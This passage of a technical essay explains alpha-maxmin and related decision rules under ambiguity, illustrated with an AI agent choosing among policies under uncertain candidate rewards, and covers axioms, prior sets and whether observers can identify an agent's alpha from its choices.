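Suppose the designer is willing to assume only that each of the three candidates has a probability of at least 0.2. That fixes 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4 to be divided among them in any way. For Help and film, with values 7, 3 and 5, the fixed part contributes 0.2 × (7 + 3 + 5) = 3. The remaining 0.4 adds least when it all goes to R2 (0.4 × 3 = 1.2) and most when it all goes to R1 (0.4 × 7 = 2.8). The expected value therefore lies between 4.2 and 5.8, and the score is 4.2α + 5.8(1 − α) = 5.8 − 1.6α. The same steps give the other rows.

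| Policy | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Score | Score at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage videos | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 − 4α | 3.4 |
| Help and film | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 − 1.6α | 4.6 |
| Keep to routine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the Hurwicz rule, Help and film won only when alpha was between 1/2 and 3/4. Now it wins at every alpha above 1/4, including full pessimism. Suppose instead that the only restriction on P is the designer's other judgement, that R1 is at least as probable as R2. The extreme priors then put all the probability on R1, put all of it on R3, or split it evenly between R1 and R2. The expected reward of Help and film ranges from 5 to 7 and that of Stage videos from 0 to 5, so Help and film wins at every alpha.

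A prior set also removes two of the Hurwicz rule's problems. In the 100-candidate example, that rule tied a policy worth 10 under 99 candidates with a policy worth 10 under just one. If every candidate has a probability of at least 0.005, the first policy's expected value ranges from 4.95 to 9.95 and the second's from 0.05 to 5.05, so the first leads by 4.9 at every alpha. If every prior in P gives each candidate at least some fixed positive probability, raising any value in a policy's row raises both its lowest and highest expected values, so alpha-maxmin also respects strict dominance.

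Opposed rewards also become easier to handle. In Filan's example, a policy worth v under one candidate is worth −v under the other. If the first candidate's probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a policy with positive v has an expected value between −0.2v and 0.6v, so its score is (0.6 − 0.8α)v. The agent pursues the first goal when α is below 0.75 and achieves nothing under either candidate when α is above 0.75. Under the Hurwicz rule, it would pursue the largest effect in either direction or no effect.

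These results depend on how the designer chooses P, and a poor choice brings back the problem of duplicates. If the designer adds the near-copy of R2 to the list and keeps the minimum probability of 0.2 for each candidate, Stage videos ranges from 4.4 to 6.4 and Help and film from 4.2 to 5, so the agent stages videos at every alpha, even the most pessimistic. If the designer instead uses the comparative judgement, requiring R1 to be at least as probable as the two video candidates together, the copy changes nothing.

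### Mixing policies

Most axioms for these rules concern mixtures. To mix two policies, the agent follows one with some probability and the other the rest of the time, so the mixture's value under each candidate is the corresponding average of the two rows. A *constant act* has the same value under every candidate, as Keep to routine does. (For economists a constant act yields the same outcome in every state. For this agent one outcome can have different values under different candidates, so "constant" has to mean constant in points, and the points need a common scale.)

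The Hurwicz rule violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third policy into two options, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. Ambiguity gives a reason to accept the violation. Suppose every distribution is admissible and α = 1, so that each policy is scored by its lowest value. Keep to routine then beats Stage videos by 4 to 0. If each is mixed with Help and film, with 60% of the weight on Help and film, the Stage videos mixture has values 4.2, 5.8 and 3.8, and the Keep to routine mixture has values 5.8, 3.4 and 4.6. The preference reverses, since the Stage videos mixture now has the higher lowest value, 3.8 against 3.4. Stage videos is a poor policy alone but a good hedge for Help and film, because it does best under R2, where Help and film does worst.

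A constant act can't hedge anything. *Certainty independence* therefore keeps the independence requirement only for mixtures with constant acts. It is one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, which Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, sets out:

- *Weak order.* The agent can rank any two policies, and its ranking is transitive.
- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two policies with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
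- *Continuity.* If one policy is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and others are worse.
- *Monotonicity.* A policy at least as good under every candidate is at least as good overall.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If one policy is at least as good as another, so is any mixture of the two.

These axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises its minimum expected utility over some set of priors. Replacing the uncertainty aversion axiom with its opposite, a dislike of mixing, gives the fully optimistic rule.

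A designer has good reasons to want the first, third and fourth axioms. An agent that must act needs some ranking of its options, although the ranking may not need to be complete if the agent can stop and consult a person. Certainty independence is more doubtful. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) gives the standard objection that someone who prefers an option merely because it is less ambiguous may change her mind when both options are mixed with a large share of the same sure outcome. A designer might similarly accept a bold policy in a trial that reaches 1% of users, while everyone else gets the routine one, but refuse the bold policy at full scale. The axiom forbids this combination of choices, with some justification, since a hundred such trials, each on a different 1% of users, would apply the bold policy to everyone.

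Uncertainty aversion suits an agent that should hedge between plausible goals, but alpha-maxmin with some optimism can violate it. Under the Hurwicz rule, the hedge (0, 5, 5) scored 5(1 − α) less than either of the two policies it averages. With a minimum probability of 0.2 for each candidate, the gap shrinks to 2(1 − α), so narrowing the prior set weakens but does not remove the bias against hedging.

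### The search for axioms between the extremes

Without uncertainty aversion, the remaining axioms also allow rules other than alpha-maxmin. Hartmann mentions a rule for three states that values each option at its second-best outcome. In the happy-videos table, this rule gives 2 for Stage videos, 5 for Help and film and 4 for Keep to routine. It satisfies every axiom on the list except uncertainty aversion, but no combination of alpha and prior set reproduces its rankings over all possible policies. A theorem that characterizes alpha-maxmin therefore needs a further condition to exclude such rules.

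Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci (2004) tried to obtain both the prior set and the condition from choices alone. As Frick and colleagues describe the method, a preference between two acts is unambiguous if it still holds when both are mixed with any third act in any proportion. There is then a set of distributions such that one act is unambiguously better than another when it has the higher expected utility under all of them. A further axiom requires two acts to be equally good if they have the same range of unambiguous sure equivalents, and the result is alpha-maxmin over that set of distributions.

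Jürgen Eichberger and three co-authors (2011) found that with finitely many states, the 2004 axioms allow only three kinds of decision-maker: α = 1, α = 0, or a single prior. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, every distribution over them is admissible, and α = 3/4. The agent puts weight 3/4 on whichever candidate is worse for a policy and 1/4 on the other, so in effect it never uses a probability outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Its unambiguous preferences are those on which all the distributions in that range agree. The set recovered from its choices is therefore smaller than the set it started with, but the axioms require the two sets to be the same. A designer with a finite list of candidates can't use these axioms to justify moderate pessimism, and has no evident reason to adopt them.

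Other theorems fix the shape of the prior set in advance. In the *neo-additive* model of Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), the decision-maker has one reference distribution ν and a degree of distrust in it, δ, between 0 and 1. The prior set contains every blend that gives weight 1 − δ to ν and δ to some other distribution. The score is then

(1 − δ) × (expected value under ν) + δ × (Hurwicz score)

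Requiring each candidate to have a probability of at least 0.2 is an example, with ν giving equal probabilities and δ = 0.4. A designer who likes averaging but doesn't trust her weights could start with this approach.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2015) studied a differently shaped set of priors, in which the decision-maker knows the probabilities of some events and is ignorant of everything those probabilities leave open. This suits a designer who can assign probabilities to kinds of goal but not to the variants within a kind. She might give the video candidates a third of the probability in total, without dividing it among them. Exact copies of a candidate then make no difference, and if two video candidates assign different values to a policy, alpha applies only to the difference.

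### An uncontroversial ranking and a forced choice

Frick and colleagues obtained axioms for alpha-maxmin with a prior set of any shape by giving the decision-maker two rankings. The *objective ranking* contains the comparisons she considers uncontroversial and may leave many options unranked. The *forced-choice ranking* is complete and records what she picks when she must choose. Both rankings come from the same prior set P. One policy is objectively at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every prior in P, while forced choices follow alpha-maxmin over P.

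If each candidate has a probability of at least 0.2, Help and film is objectively better than Keep to routine, because its lowest expected value, 4.2, exceeds Keep to routine's 4. Help and film is not objectively better or worse than Stage videos, because their ranking depends on the probabilities. With probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Help and film has an expected value of 5.8 and Stage videos 2.4, but when R2 has probability 0.6, Stage videos has 6.4 and Help and film 4.2.

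Both rankings must be transitive, monotonic, continuous and not wholly indifferent. The objective ranking must also compare all constant acts and satisfy full independence. The forced-choice ranking must be complete but needs only certainty independence. These conditions don't yet connect the two rankings, and *security-potential dominance* does that through comparisons with constant acts:

- A policy is *more secure* than another if it is objectively at least as good as every constant act that the other is objectively at least as good as.
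- A policy has *more potential* than another if every constant act that fails to be objectively at least as good as the other also fails to be objectively at least as good as it.
- If a policy is both more secure and has more potential than another, the agent must weakly prefer it when forced to choose.

Given the unanimity rule, one option is "more secure" than another if its lowest expected value is at least as high, and it has "more potential" if its highest expected value is at least as high. Help and film is more secure than Stage videos (4.2 against 2.4) but has less potential (5.8 against 6.4), so the axiom doesn't determine which to choose.

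The proof that only a weighted average can settle such choices is short. If two policies have the same lowest expected value m and the same highest expected value M, each is as secure as the other and has as much potential, so the agent must be indifferent between them. A policy's score therefore depends on m and M alone. Certainty independence, with the other conditions, makes scores respond in step when every value shifts by a constant or is multiplied by a positive number. Security-potential dominance also ensures that raising m or M never lowers the score. These are the three requirements that turned an interval into a Hurwicz score, so the same argument gives, for some alpha between 0 and 1,

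score = αm + (1 − α)M

The new axiom does the work that merging candidates did for Arrow and Hurwicz, which is to make everything between the extremes irrelevant.

The two rankings also determine both alpha and P. For any two different closed, convex prior sets, some comparison is unanimous under one set but not the other, so only one P fits the objective ranking. Once P is known, one indifference fixes alpha. If the agent is indifferent between Help and film and a constant act worth 4.6, then 5.8 − 1.6α = 4.6 and α = 0.75. If P has only one member, alpha has no effect and can take any value. Forced choices alone don't determine alpha and P, because different pairs can produce the same choices. Frick and colleagues also show that a higher alpha means a stronger orientation towards security even between decision-makers with different prior sets, so one agent can meaningfully be called more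 pessimistic than another when the two disagree about the candidates. The same framework supports a theorem on updating.

#### Should a designer accept the axiom?

Security-potential dominance ignores which candidate produces which value. Suppose a policy does less for people and films more, and is worth 3, 7.5 and 5 under the three candidates. With a minimum probability of 0.2 for each candidate, its expected value ranges from 4.3 to 6.1, and both ends are higher than those for Help and film. The axiom therefore makes the agent prefer this policy at every alpha, although it is worth 4 points less than Help and film if R1 is right. If a designer finds this wrong, it is probably because she thinks R1 is more likely than R2, which the prior set doesn't yet reflect. Requiring R1 to be at least as probable as R2 changes the ranges to 4.3–5.2 for the filming policy and 5–5.8 for Help and film,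 so the axiom now favours Help and film. The axiom is reasonable to the extent that P already contains everything the designer knows about the candidates. Alpha-maxmin cannot take account of a reason for caring about R1 that has nothing to do with its probability.

Designers may find a rival axiom more natural. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010) used the same pair of rankings but required *caution*, meaning that the agent must choose a constant act over any policy that is not objectively at least as good. The happy-videos agent would then leave its routine only when every admissible prior supports doing so. This sounds like an ordinary safety rule, and together with the other conditions it forces alpha to be 1. A designer who sets alpha lower therefore allows the agent to sometimes give up a sure outcome when the admissible priors disagree about whether it should.

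We need to say what the objective ranking means for a machine. Frick and colleagues mention the proposal that objective choices are those a person would not pay to be able to revise. An experimenter could identify them by charging a small fee for the option to revise. An agent could similarly act at once when the priors agree and consult someone when they don't, despite the extra effort. Alpha would then matter only when nobody was available to consult.

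*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* derives alpha-maxmin from a less demanding incomplete ranking, which prefers one policy to another only if its lowest and highest expected values are both at least as high as the other's. Any complete ranking that extends this one and satisfies continuity, monotonicity and certainty independence must be an alpha-maxmin ranking with the same alpha for every policy. In this derivation, alpha only decides cases where one policy has the higher minimum and the other has the higher maximum.

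The paper also allows the pessimistic and optimistic evaluations to use different sets of priors, as long as the sets overlap. This could suit a designer who wants the agent to take remote dangers more seriously than remote opportunities. If the lowest expected value is taken over all distributions and the highest over only those giving each candidate a probability of at least 0.2, Stage videos scores 6.4 − 6.4α and Help and film scores 5.8 − 2.8α. Help and film scores highest for α between 1/6 and about 0.64. If the optimistic set shrinks to one distribution, the rule averages the pessimistic value with the expected value under that distribution, and an action's score never exceeds that expected value.

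### Mirrored policies

Frick and colleagues need the objective ranking as an extra input. For every alpha except 1/2, Hartmann found axioms that use only ordinary choices and place no restriction on the shape of P. Hartmann later published a journal article, *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (2023).

Two acts form a *complementary pair* if mixing them half and half gives a constant act. Stage videos is worth 0, 10 and 2 under the three candidates. Its complement around 5 is worth 10, 0 and 8, roughly what the agent would achieve by making people happy off camera, and the half-and-half mixture is worth 5 under every candidate. Each act does well exactly where the other does badly, so the prior that gives one its lowest expected value gives the other its highest.

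That symmetry allows an observer who knows alpha to separate the two extremes. Let S be a policy's score, S′ the score of its complement, and c the constant value of their mixture. Then the policy's lowest expected value is

m = [αS + (1 − α)S′ − 2(1 − α)c] / (2α − 1)

With a minimum of 0.2 for each candidate and α = 0.75, Stage videos scores 3.4 and its complement, which ranges from 3.6 to 7.6, scores 4.6. The formula gives (2.55 + 1.15 − 2.5)/0.5 = 2.4, which is the lowest expected value for Stage videos in the table. Hartmann calls the rule that ranks acts by m the agent's "pessimistic twin". The twin has the same set of priors as the agent but an alpha of 1, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem applies to it. Hartmann then had to translate the twin's properties into conditions on the agent's own choices.

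The two main conditions compare pairs, each consisting of a policy and its complement, which mirror each other around a level shared by all the pairs compared. A pair's score is the weighted sum of its members' sure equivalents, with weight α on the policy and 1 − α on the complement. When α is above 1/2, *α-monotonicity* requires that replacing the policy with one that is at least as good under every candidate never lower the score, even though the complement gets worse. *α-ambiguity attitude* requires that mixing two pairs member by member produce a pair that scores no lower than the lower-scoring of the two. An agent may therefore dislike a particular mixture of policies, but it must then like the mixture of their complements enough to compensate. When α is below 1/2, the inequalities in both conditions reverse.

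At α = 1/2 the formula divides by zero. The scores of a policy and its complement then add up to 2c whatever the prior set, so the pair gives no information about m. The scores also add up to 2c under the rule that values an option at the second-best of its three outcomes, and Hartmann uses this rule to show that the conditions with 1/2 in place of α are not enough.

Hartmann's axioms contain alpha, so they can't justify choosing one value of it over another. Frick and colleagues remarked in 2021 that nobody knew how to characterise the general model from choices without naming alpha in the axioms. A designer also wouldn't want α-monotonicity for its own sake, though she might want dominance or a taste for hedging. The axioms are more useful for testing an agent that supposedly uses α = 0.75, since an auditor could present it with mirrored pairs and look for violations.

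### Two selves

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) represents alpha-maxmin as a game between an optimistic and a pessimistic self, one for each term of the formula. In the simplest version, each self picks a prior from P, and the agent's final probability distribution gives weight 1 − α to the optimist's prior and α to the pessimist's. The optimist picks the prior that gives the policy its highest expected value and the pessimist picks the one that gives it its lowest, so the policy's expected value under the blend is its alpha-maxmin score.

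Such models use the selves to interpret a formula. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from two selves that each have their own preferences, and derives alpha-maxmin by imposing consistency requirements on how the decision-maker combines them. It does this first for a setting with objective information about probabilities and then for a fully subjective one. The two selves are a metaphor when the decision-maker is a person, but the designer of an AI agent could build them as separate evaluators, one reporting the lowest expected value and the other the highest. She would then have a concrete reason to require the agent to follow them whenever they agree. She would still have to choose alpha, which sets how much influence each evaluator has when they disagree.

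### Known ranges and soft boundaries

Brian Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2021) separates alpha from the prior set by adding options with a known range of probabilities. One such option is a bet on red from an urn of 100 red and blue balls, with at least 25 of each color. Suppose the decision-maker is indifferent between that bet and a bet on some event, and also between a bet on blue and a bet against the event. Her evaluation of the event then matches a probability range from 0.25 to 0.75. The sure value she puts on a known range determines alpha, as it does for the Hurwicz rule.

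Hill's central axiom, *Attitude Coherence*, rules out preferences that seem to show both a dislike and a liking of imprecision. Someone who prefers a precise lottery to a bet on an event, and the complementary lottery to a bet against it, apparently dislikes imprecision, so she shouldn't also prefer wholly imprecise prospects to both bets. A designer has little reason to object to this. The model makes a stronger assumption that the same alpha governs both stated ranges and the decision-maker's own uncertainty. An agent might be far more cautious when unsure what people want than when unsure what an urn contains, and its choices about urns would then be a poor guide to its behaviour towards people.

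The model also extends beyond prior sets with sharp boundaries. A designer who says that each candidate has a probability of at least 0.2 can hardly defend 0.2 against 0.19. One of Hill's special cases allows every distribution but attaches a cost c(p) to each, which is higher for less plausible ones. The score becomes

α × min over p of [Eₚ(π) + c(p)] + (1 − α) × max over p of [Eₚ(π) − c(p)]

Ordinary alpha-maxmin corresponds to a penalty of zero inside P and infinity outside it. Another version makes the penalty proportional to how far p is from a reference distribution, as measured by relative entropy. If the reference gives every candidate some probability, the agent behaves almost like an averaging agent when little is at stake, because the penalties outweigh small differences in value. When the stakes are very large, the penalties are negligible by comparison, and the agent behaves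 almost like a Hurwicz agent.

The version with general costs answers the objection about dilution. It replaces certainty independence with a weaker axiom, under which the ranking of two mixtures may depend on the weight on the constant but not on which constant it is. The agent can then be bold in the 1% trial and cautious at full scale with the same alpha. The drawbacks are that the designer must specify a cost function and that the agent may take risks in many small trials that it would refuse in one large one.

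Theorists have also applied Hurwicz's weighting to things other than priors. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026) derives a criterion for judging statistical procedures as the sample grows. Its alpha weights the upper and lower limits of a sequence of evaluations, but the criterion remains fully pessimistic about the unknown parameter, as in ordinary maxmin. A designer unsure which reward is right would need to set the degree of pessimism about the parameter itself, which this alpha does not control.

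## Why choices may not reveal alpha

Alpha-maxmin gives a designer two ways to make an agent more cautious. She can raise alpha or, if alpha is above 1/2, widen the prior set. Either change can lower the score of a policy whose value depends on which candidate reward is right. Someone who sees only the agent's choices may therefore be unable to tell a fully pessimistic agent with a narrow prior set from a mildly pessimistic one with a wide set.

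### Two candidates

Suppose there are two candidates, and the prior set contains every distribution that gives the first a probability between c − r and c + r. A policy is worth a if the first candidate is right and b if the second is. Its expected value at probability p is b + p(a − b), so moving p from c to either end of the range changes the expected value by r × |a − b|. The lowest expected value is the value at c minus this amount, and the highest is the value at c plus it. Weighting the two by α and 1 − α gives

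score = (value at c) − (2α − 1) × r × |a − b|

Alpha and r enter the score only through the product (2α − 1) × r, so two agents with the same c and the same product rank every policy the same way. For example, suppose one agent has α = 3/4 and a range from 1/6 to 5/6, while another has α = 1 and a range from 1/3 to 2/3. In both cases c is 1/2 and the product is 1/6. Both agents therefore give a score of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 to a policy worth 1 if the first candidate is right and 0 otherwise.

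Other pairs fit too. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so r is at most 1/2 here, and a product of 1/6 requires an alpha of at least 2/3. When alpha is 2/3, r is 1/2, so the prior set contains every distribution and the rule is the Hurwicz rule. The same behaviour could therefore come from a moderately pessimistic agent that knows nothing about the candidates, a fully pessimistic agent that knows a fair amount, or an agent anywhere in between.

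Choices do reveal c and the product. A unit bet on the first candidate scores c minus the product, and a unit bet on the second scores 1 − c minus the product. The difference between the two scores gives c, and their sum gives the product. Alpha is above 1/2 if the scores add up to less than 1, and below 1/2 if they add up to more than 1.

A sum of exactly 1 is the least informative result. Either r is 0, in which case alpha has no effect, or alpha is 1/2, in which case r has no effect. An agent with an alpha of 1/2 that knows nothing about the two candidates acts exactly like one that is sure each has a probability of 1/2.

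### More than two candidates

*A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi, 2005) describes the same trade-off in another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A fully pessimistic person (α = 1) who thinks the probability of green lies between 1/6 and 1/2 makes the same choices as a person with α = 3/4 who allows any probability of green from 0 to 2/3. Every alpha from 3/4 to 1 fits these choices, each with its own prior set. A person's choices alone therefore don't show which set contains the probabilities she considers possible, which undermines the usual reading of the prior set as her beliefs and alpha as her attitude to ambiguity.

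The two-candidate formula extends to any prior set. Let m and M be a policy's lowest and highest expected values. Its alpha-maxmin score is then

(m + M)/2 − (2α − 1) × (M − m)/2

A policy and its mirror image have the same gap between m and M, so their two scores determine the midpoint and the product of (2α − 1) and the gap. Two combinations of alpha and prior set give the same ranking of all possible policies exactly when both quantities match for every policy.

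Frick and colleagues, extending a result of Siniscalchi's, describe the prior sets that meet this condition. For a number γ of at least 1, the *γ-expansion* of a prior set P contains every distribution of the form

γν + (1 − γ)ν′, with ν and ν′ in P

This equals ν + (γ − 1)(ν − ν′), so the expansion pushes each prior away from every other prior in the set. All the results must be probability distributions, which limits how large γ can be.

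Now take two pairs, (α₁, P₁) and (α₂, P₂), with both alphas above 1/2 and α₁ no higher than α₂. Provided neither set contains just one prior, the pairs produce the same preferences if and only if P₁ is the γ-expansion of P₂ for

γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1)

The expansion leaves every midpoint unchanged and multiplies every gap by 2γ − 1, which equals (2α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1), so the wider gaps exactly offset the lower alpha. If both alphas are below 1/2, P₂ is the expansion of P₁, with γ = (1 − α₁ − α₂)/(1 − 2α₂). No pair with alpha above 1/2 matches a pair with alpha below 1/2.

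The happy-videos agent with α = 3/4 and a minimum probability of 0.2 for each candidate has a double of this kind. Expanding the agent's prior set by γ = 3/2 gives the set of all distributions in which no candidate has a probability above 0.8. The formula gives the double an alpha of 5/8.

| Policy | Range, each candidate at least 0.2 | Score at α = 3/4 | Range, no candidate above 0.8 | Score at α = 5/8 |
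|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage videos | 2.4 to 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Help and film | 4.2 to 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Keep to routine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores would also agree for any other policy the designer added. With these two alphas, the judgements "every candidate has at least a one-in-five chance" and "no candidate has more than a four-in-five chance" lead to the same behaviour, even though a designer could hold the second without the first.

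A cautious agent's choices often fit more than one pairing of alpha and prior set. Siniscalchi proves that if every prior of a fully pessimistic agent gives each candidate a probability of at least ε, then every alpha above 1 − ε also fits its choices, with a larger prior set. For a minimum of 0.2, this guarantees that every alpha above 0.8 fits, and the expansion formula shows that the alphas from 0.75 to 0.8 fit too. He also shows that a suitably symmetric prior set could shrink indefinitely if alpha could exceed 1. In the two-candidate example, a range from 5/12 to 7/12 would need an alpha of 1.5, so only the cap on alpha limits how small the prior set can be.

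Hartmann shows that the alphas that fit a given preference always form a closed interval. This follows from his two axioms about mirrored policies. As alpha falls towards 1/2, α-monotonicity becomes harder to satisfy, so it sets the lowest alpha that fits. α-ambiguity attitude becomes easier to satisfy, so it sets the highest. In one of his examples with three states, the probabilities may differ from (3/8, 1/4, 3/8) by up to 1/8 each, and alpha is 3/4. The same preferences also fit α = 5/8 with differences of up to 1/4, and α = 1 with differences of up to 1/16.

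When alpha is at the endpoint of its interval closest to 1/2, the prior set is as large as it can be. Some prior in the set then gives probability zero to at least one possibility, because otherwise the set could expand slightly further. In the happy-videos example, (0.8, 0.2, 0) is such a prior.

An alpha of exactly 1/2 causes a worse problem. For any other alpha, only one prior set fits a given preference, so an observer who learned alpha from another source could work out the set. At 1/2 the score is the midpoint, and very different sets can share all their midpoints. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. In one set, the first state has a probability of exactly 1/3 and the second may vary a little around 1/3. In the other set, the second is fixed at 1/3 and the first may vary. Neither set contains the other, but at α = 1/2 both lead the agent to take a plain average across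 the three states.

### When a full ranking does reveal alpha

For some prior sets, no other set paired with a different alpha produces the same choices. A set that touches the boundary of the probability simplex can't be expanded, and some sets can't be shrunk either. The Hurwicz rule uses the set of all distributions over the candidate rewards. With three or more candidates, that set can be neither expanded nor shrunk, so alpha is identifiable from the agent's choices.

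The full set can't expand, because it already contains every prior. It also can't shrink and produce the same ranking with a different alpha, if neither alpha is 1/2. In the full set, each candidate's probability runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 1/2. A smaller set that produced the same ranking would have to keep that midpoint and shrink every range by the same factor, so each probability would run from 1/2 − h to 1/2 + h, for some h below 1/2. Some prior in that set would give the first candidate 1/2 + h, leaving 1/2 − h for all the others together. But there are at least two others, and each must get at least 1/2 − h, so no such set exists.

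With only two candidates, the other candidate can have all of the 1/2 − h, so there is no contradiction. This is why the first example allowed every alpha from 2/3 to 1.

A Hurwicz agent with α = 3/4 gives a score of 1/4 to each of three policies worth (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) under three candidate rewards. A maximin agent that scored the first two policies at 1/4 would have to give each of the first two candidate rewards a probability of at least 1/4 under every prior in its set, so it would score (1, 1, 0) at 1/2 or more. An observer who could offer all three policies could therefore tell the agents apart.

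By similar reasoning, a prior set that requires a minimum probability for each of three or more candidates can't shrink, but it can expand. For the happy-videos agent with a minimum of 0.2 and α = 3/4, the alphas that fit its choices therefore range from 5/8 to 3/4.

These results concern a complete ranking of every possible row of values, including rows that no available policy produces. Suppose every available policy has almost the same value under the third candidate as under the second. Then no available policy is worth (1, 1, 0), and the observer is in nearly the same position as with two candidates.

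Even when the prior set is known, a finite record of choices also leaves a margin of error in alpha. Suppose an observer knows that the minimum probability is 0.2 and varies the value of the routine. The agent prefers Help and film to a routine worth 4.5, but prefers a routine worth 4.7 to Help and film. The score of Help and film, 5.8 − 1.6α, is therefore between 4.5 and 4.7, which puts alpha between about 0.69 and 0.81. If the observer has seen only that the agent chose Help and film from the original three policies, then with this prior set the choice is consistent with any alpha above 1/4, and also with plain averaging.

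### One choice can always look like maximin

For a single menu of policies, some maximin agent can imitate an alpha-maxmin agent with any alpha at all. Suppose the agent has prior set P and chooses the policy π\*. Let p\* be a prior in P that gives π\* its highest expected value. Now replace each prior p in P with the blend αp + (1 − α)p\*, and call the new set P\*. The lowest expected value of a policy π over P\* is

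α × (lowest Eₚ(π) over p in P) + (1 − α) × (expected value of π under p\*)

The first term also appears in the alpha-maxmin score. The second is no higher than the corresponding term in that score, because alpha-maxmin uses the most favourable prior in P for each policy and p\* is only one member of P. Every policy's maximin score over P\* is therefore no higher than its alpha-maxmin score. The two scores are equal for π\*, since p\* is its most favourable prior. No policy has a higher alpha-maxmin score than π\*, so none has a higher maximin score over P\*, and a maximin agent with prior set P\* may choose π\*.

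Any policy that ties with π\* under the new rule was also optimal under the original rule, because its original score is at least as high as its new one. But a policy that tied with π\* under the original rule may lose to it under the new one.

The Hurwicz agent with α = 0.6 chooses Help and film, which scores 4.6. Help and film does best when R1 is right, so p\* puts all the probability on R1. The altered set then contains every distribution that gives R1 a probability of at least 0.4. Over this set, the lowest expected value is 4.6 for Help and film, 4 for Keep to routine and 0 for Stage videos. A maximin agent that is sure R1 has at least a 40% chance of being right therefore also chooses Help and film, just like the somewhat optimistic Hurwicz agent, which rules out no probability for R1.

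Reproducing one choice is much easier than reproducing a whole ranking. At α = 0.25 the Hurwicz agent stages videos, and so does the maximin agent with the altered set, which gives R2 a probability of at least 0.75. But the maximin agent ranks Keep to routine second, with 4 against 3 for Help and film, while the Hurwicz agent ranks Help and film second, with 6 against 4. If staging videos became impossible, the two agents would choose differently. Because the Hurwicz agent's alpha is below 1/2, no maximin agent could match its choices on every menu.

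The altered prior set also depends on the policy the agent has already chosen, because p\* comes from that policy, so a designer can't use the set to avoid choosing alpha. But the construction does show that we can't tell much about how cautious a maximin agent is until its priors are specified. In the last example, a belief that R2 is probably right replaces the optimism that alpha had represented.

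An observer may see a trained agent make only one choice. Selecting one policy for a whole deployment counts as a single choice, however many actions the policy produces. To learn more about alpha, the observer would have to change the available policies or their values and let the agent choose again.

### What this means in practice

A designer who writes alpha and the prior set into the agent doesn't need to infer either, but she still has to judge them together. With a seemingly moderate alpha of 3/4 and a prior set that only stops any candidate's probability from exceeding 0.8, the agent behaves like a fully pessimistic one (alpha = 1) whose prior set gives each candidate a probability of at least 0.2. Two colleagues who argue about whether alpha should be 3/4 or 1 may therefore want the same behaviour. Which combination of alpha and prior set they choose can still matter later, because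 agents that behave identically now may choose differently after updating on new evidence.

An auditor who sees only behaviour should report a range of alphas, each with the prior set that goes with it. If an agent passes Hartmann's tests for α = 0.75, that shows 0.75 is one of the values that fit, but not that anyone programmed it. A neural network that learned its behaviour from training may not contain a separate alpha or prior set, in which case the pair only describes what the network does.

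Siniscalchi's own solution is to look for quantities that don't depend on the description. He calls a prior *plausible* if, over some group of options, the person chooses as though maximising expected value with that prior and no other. In the two-candidate example, the agent treats the first candidate's probability as 1/3 when judging policies that do better under the first candidate, and as 2/3 for policies that do better under the second. Both numbers can be inferred directly from behaviour and are the same for every pair that fits. An auditor could reasonably report them, since they show how far the agent adjusts its estimates. But the same two priors, swapped between the two groups of policies, describe an agent that is always optimistic, so the auditor must also report which prior goes with which policies.

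Comparing alpha between agents is even riskier. Suppose agent A has α = 0.9 and thinks the first of two candidates has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, while agent B has α = 0.6 and allows any probability. A unit bet on the first candidate is worth 0.46 to A and only 0.40 to B, so B behaves more cautiously despite its lower alpha. Their choices are consistent with either agent having any alpha between 0.6 and 1.

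If the prior sets are known, Frick and colleagues' comparison of pessimism applies. It pairs a policy for one agent with a policy for the other that has the same lowest and highest expected values, each calculated with that agent's own priors. For B, the unit bet's expected value ranges from 0 to 1. A has narrower priors, and a policy worth 5.5 under the first candidate and −4.5 under the second has the same range for A. A would give up this policy for a sure 0.1, while B would want a sure 0.4 to give up the unit bet. By this comparison A is more pessimistic, and it behaves more boldly on the unit bet only because it considers fewer probabilities possible. Matching the ranges exactly would take infinitely many comparisons with sure values, so Frick and colleagues also give a version of the test that a finite number of observations can refute.

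### Finding out the prior set separately

The simplest remedy is to fix the prior set from outside, for example from the designer's documented judgements about the candidates. If a policy's expected value then ranges from m to M and the agent is indifferent between that policy and a sure value s,

α = (M − s)/(M − m)

The alpha an auditor calculates depends on the prior set she assumes. Suppose the agent has α = 3/4 and gives each candidate a probability of at least 0.2, but she assumes its prior set contains every distribution. She would calculate an alpha of 0.6 from Help and film, which is worth a sure 4.6 to the agent, and 0.66 from Stage videos, which is worth 3.4. She could tell from the mismatch that her assumption was wrong. If she instead assumed that no candidate's probability exceeds 0.8, she would get 5/8 from every policy and have no sign of the error.

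Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, object that many experimental methods for separating alpha from the priors derive the prior set from a precise probability, an assumption that is hardest to justify in the situations where people need a set. Asking people for their range and paying them for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because the paper cites a proof that no continuous scoring rule can make the true probability interval strictly the best one to report.

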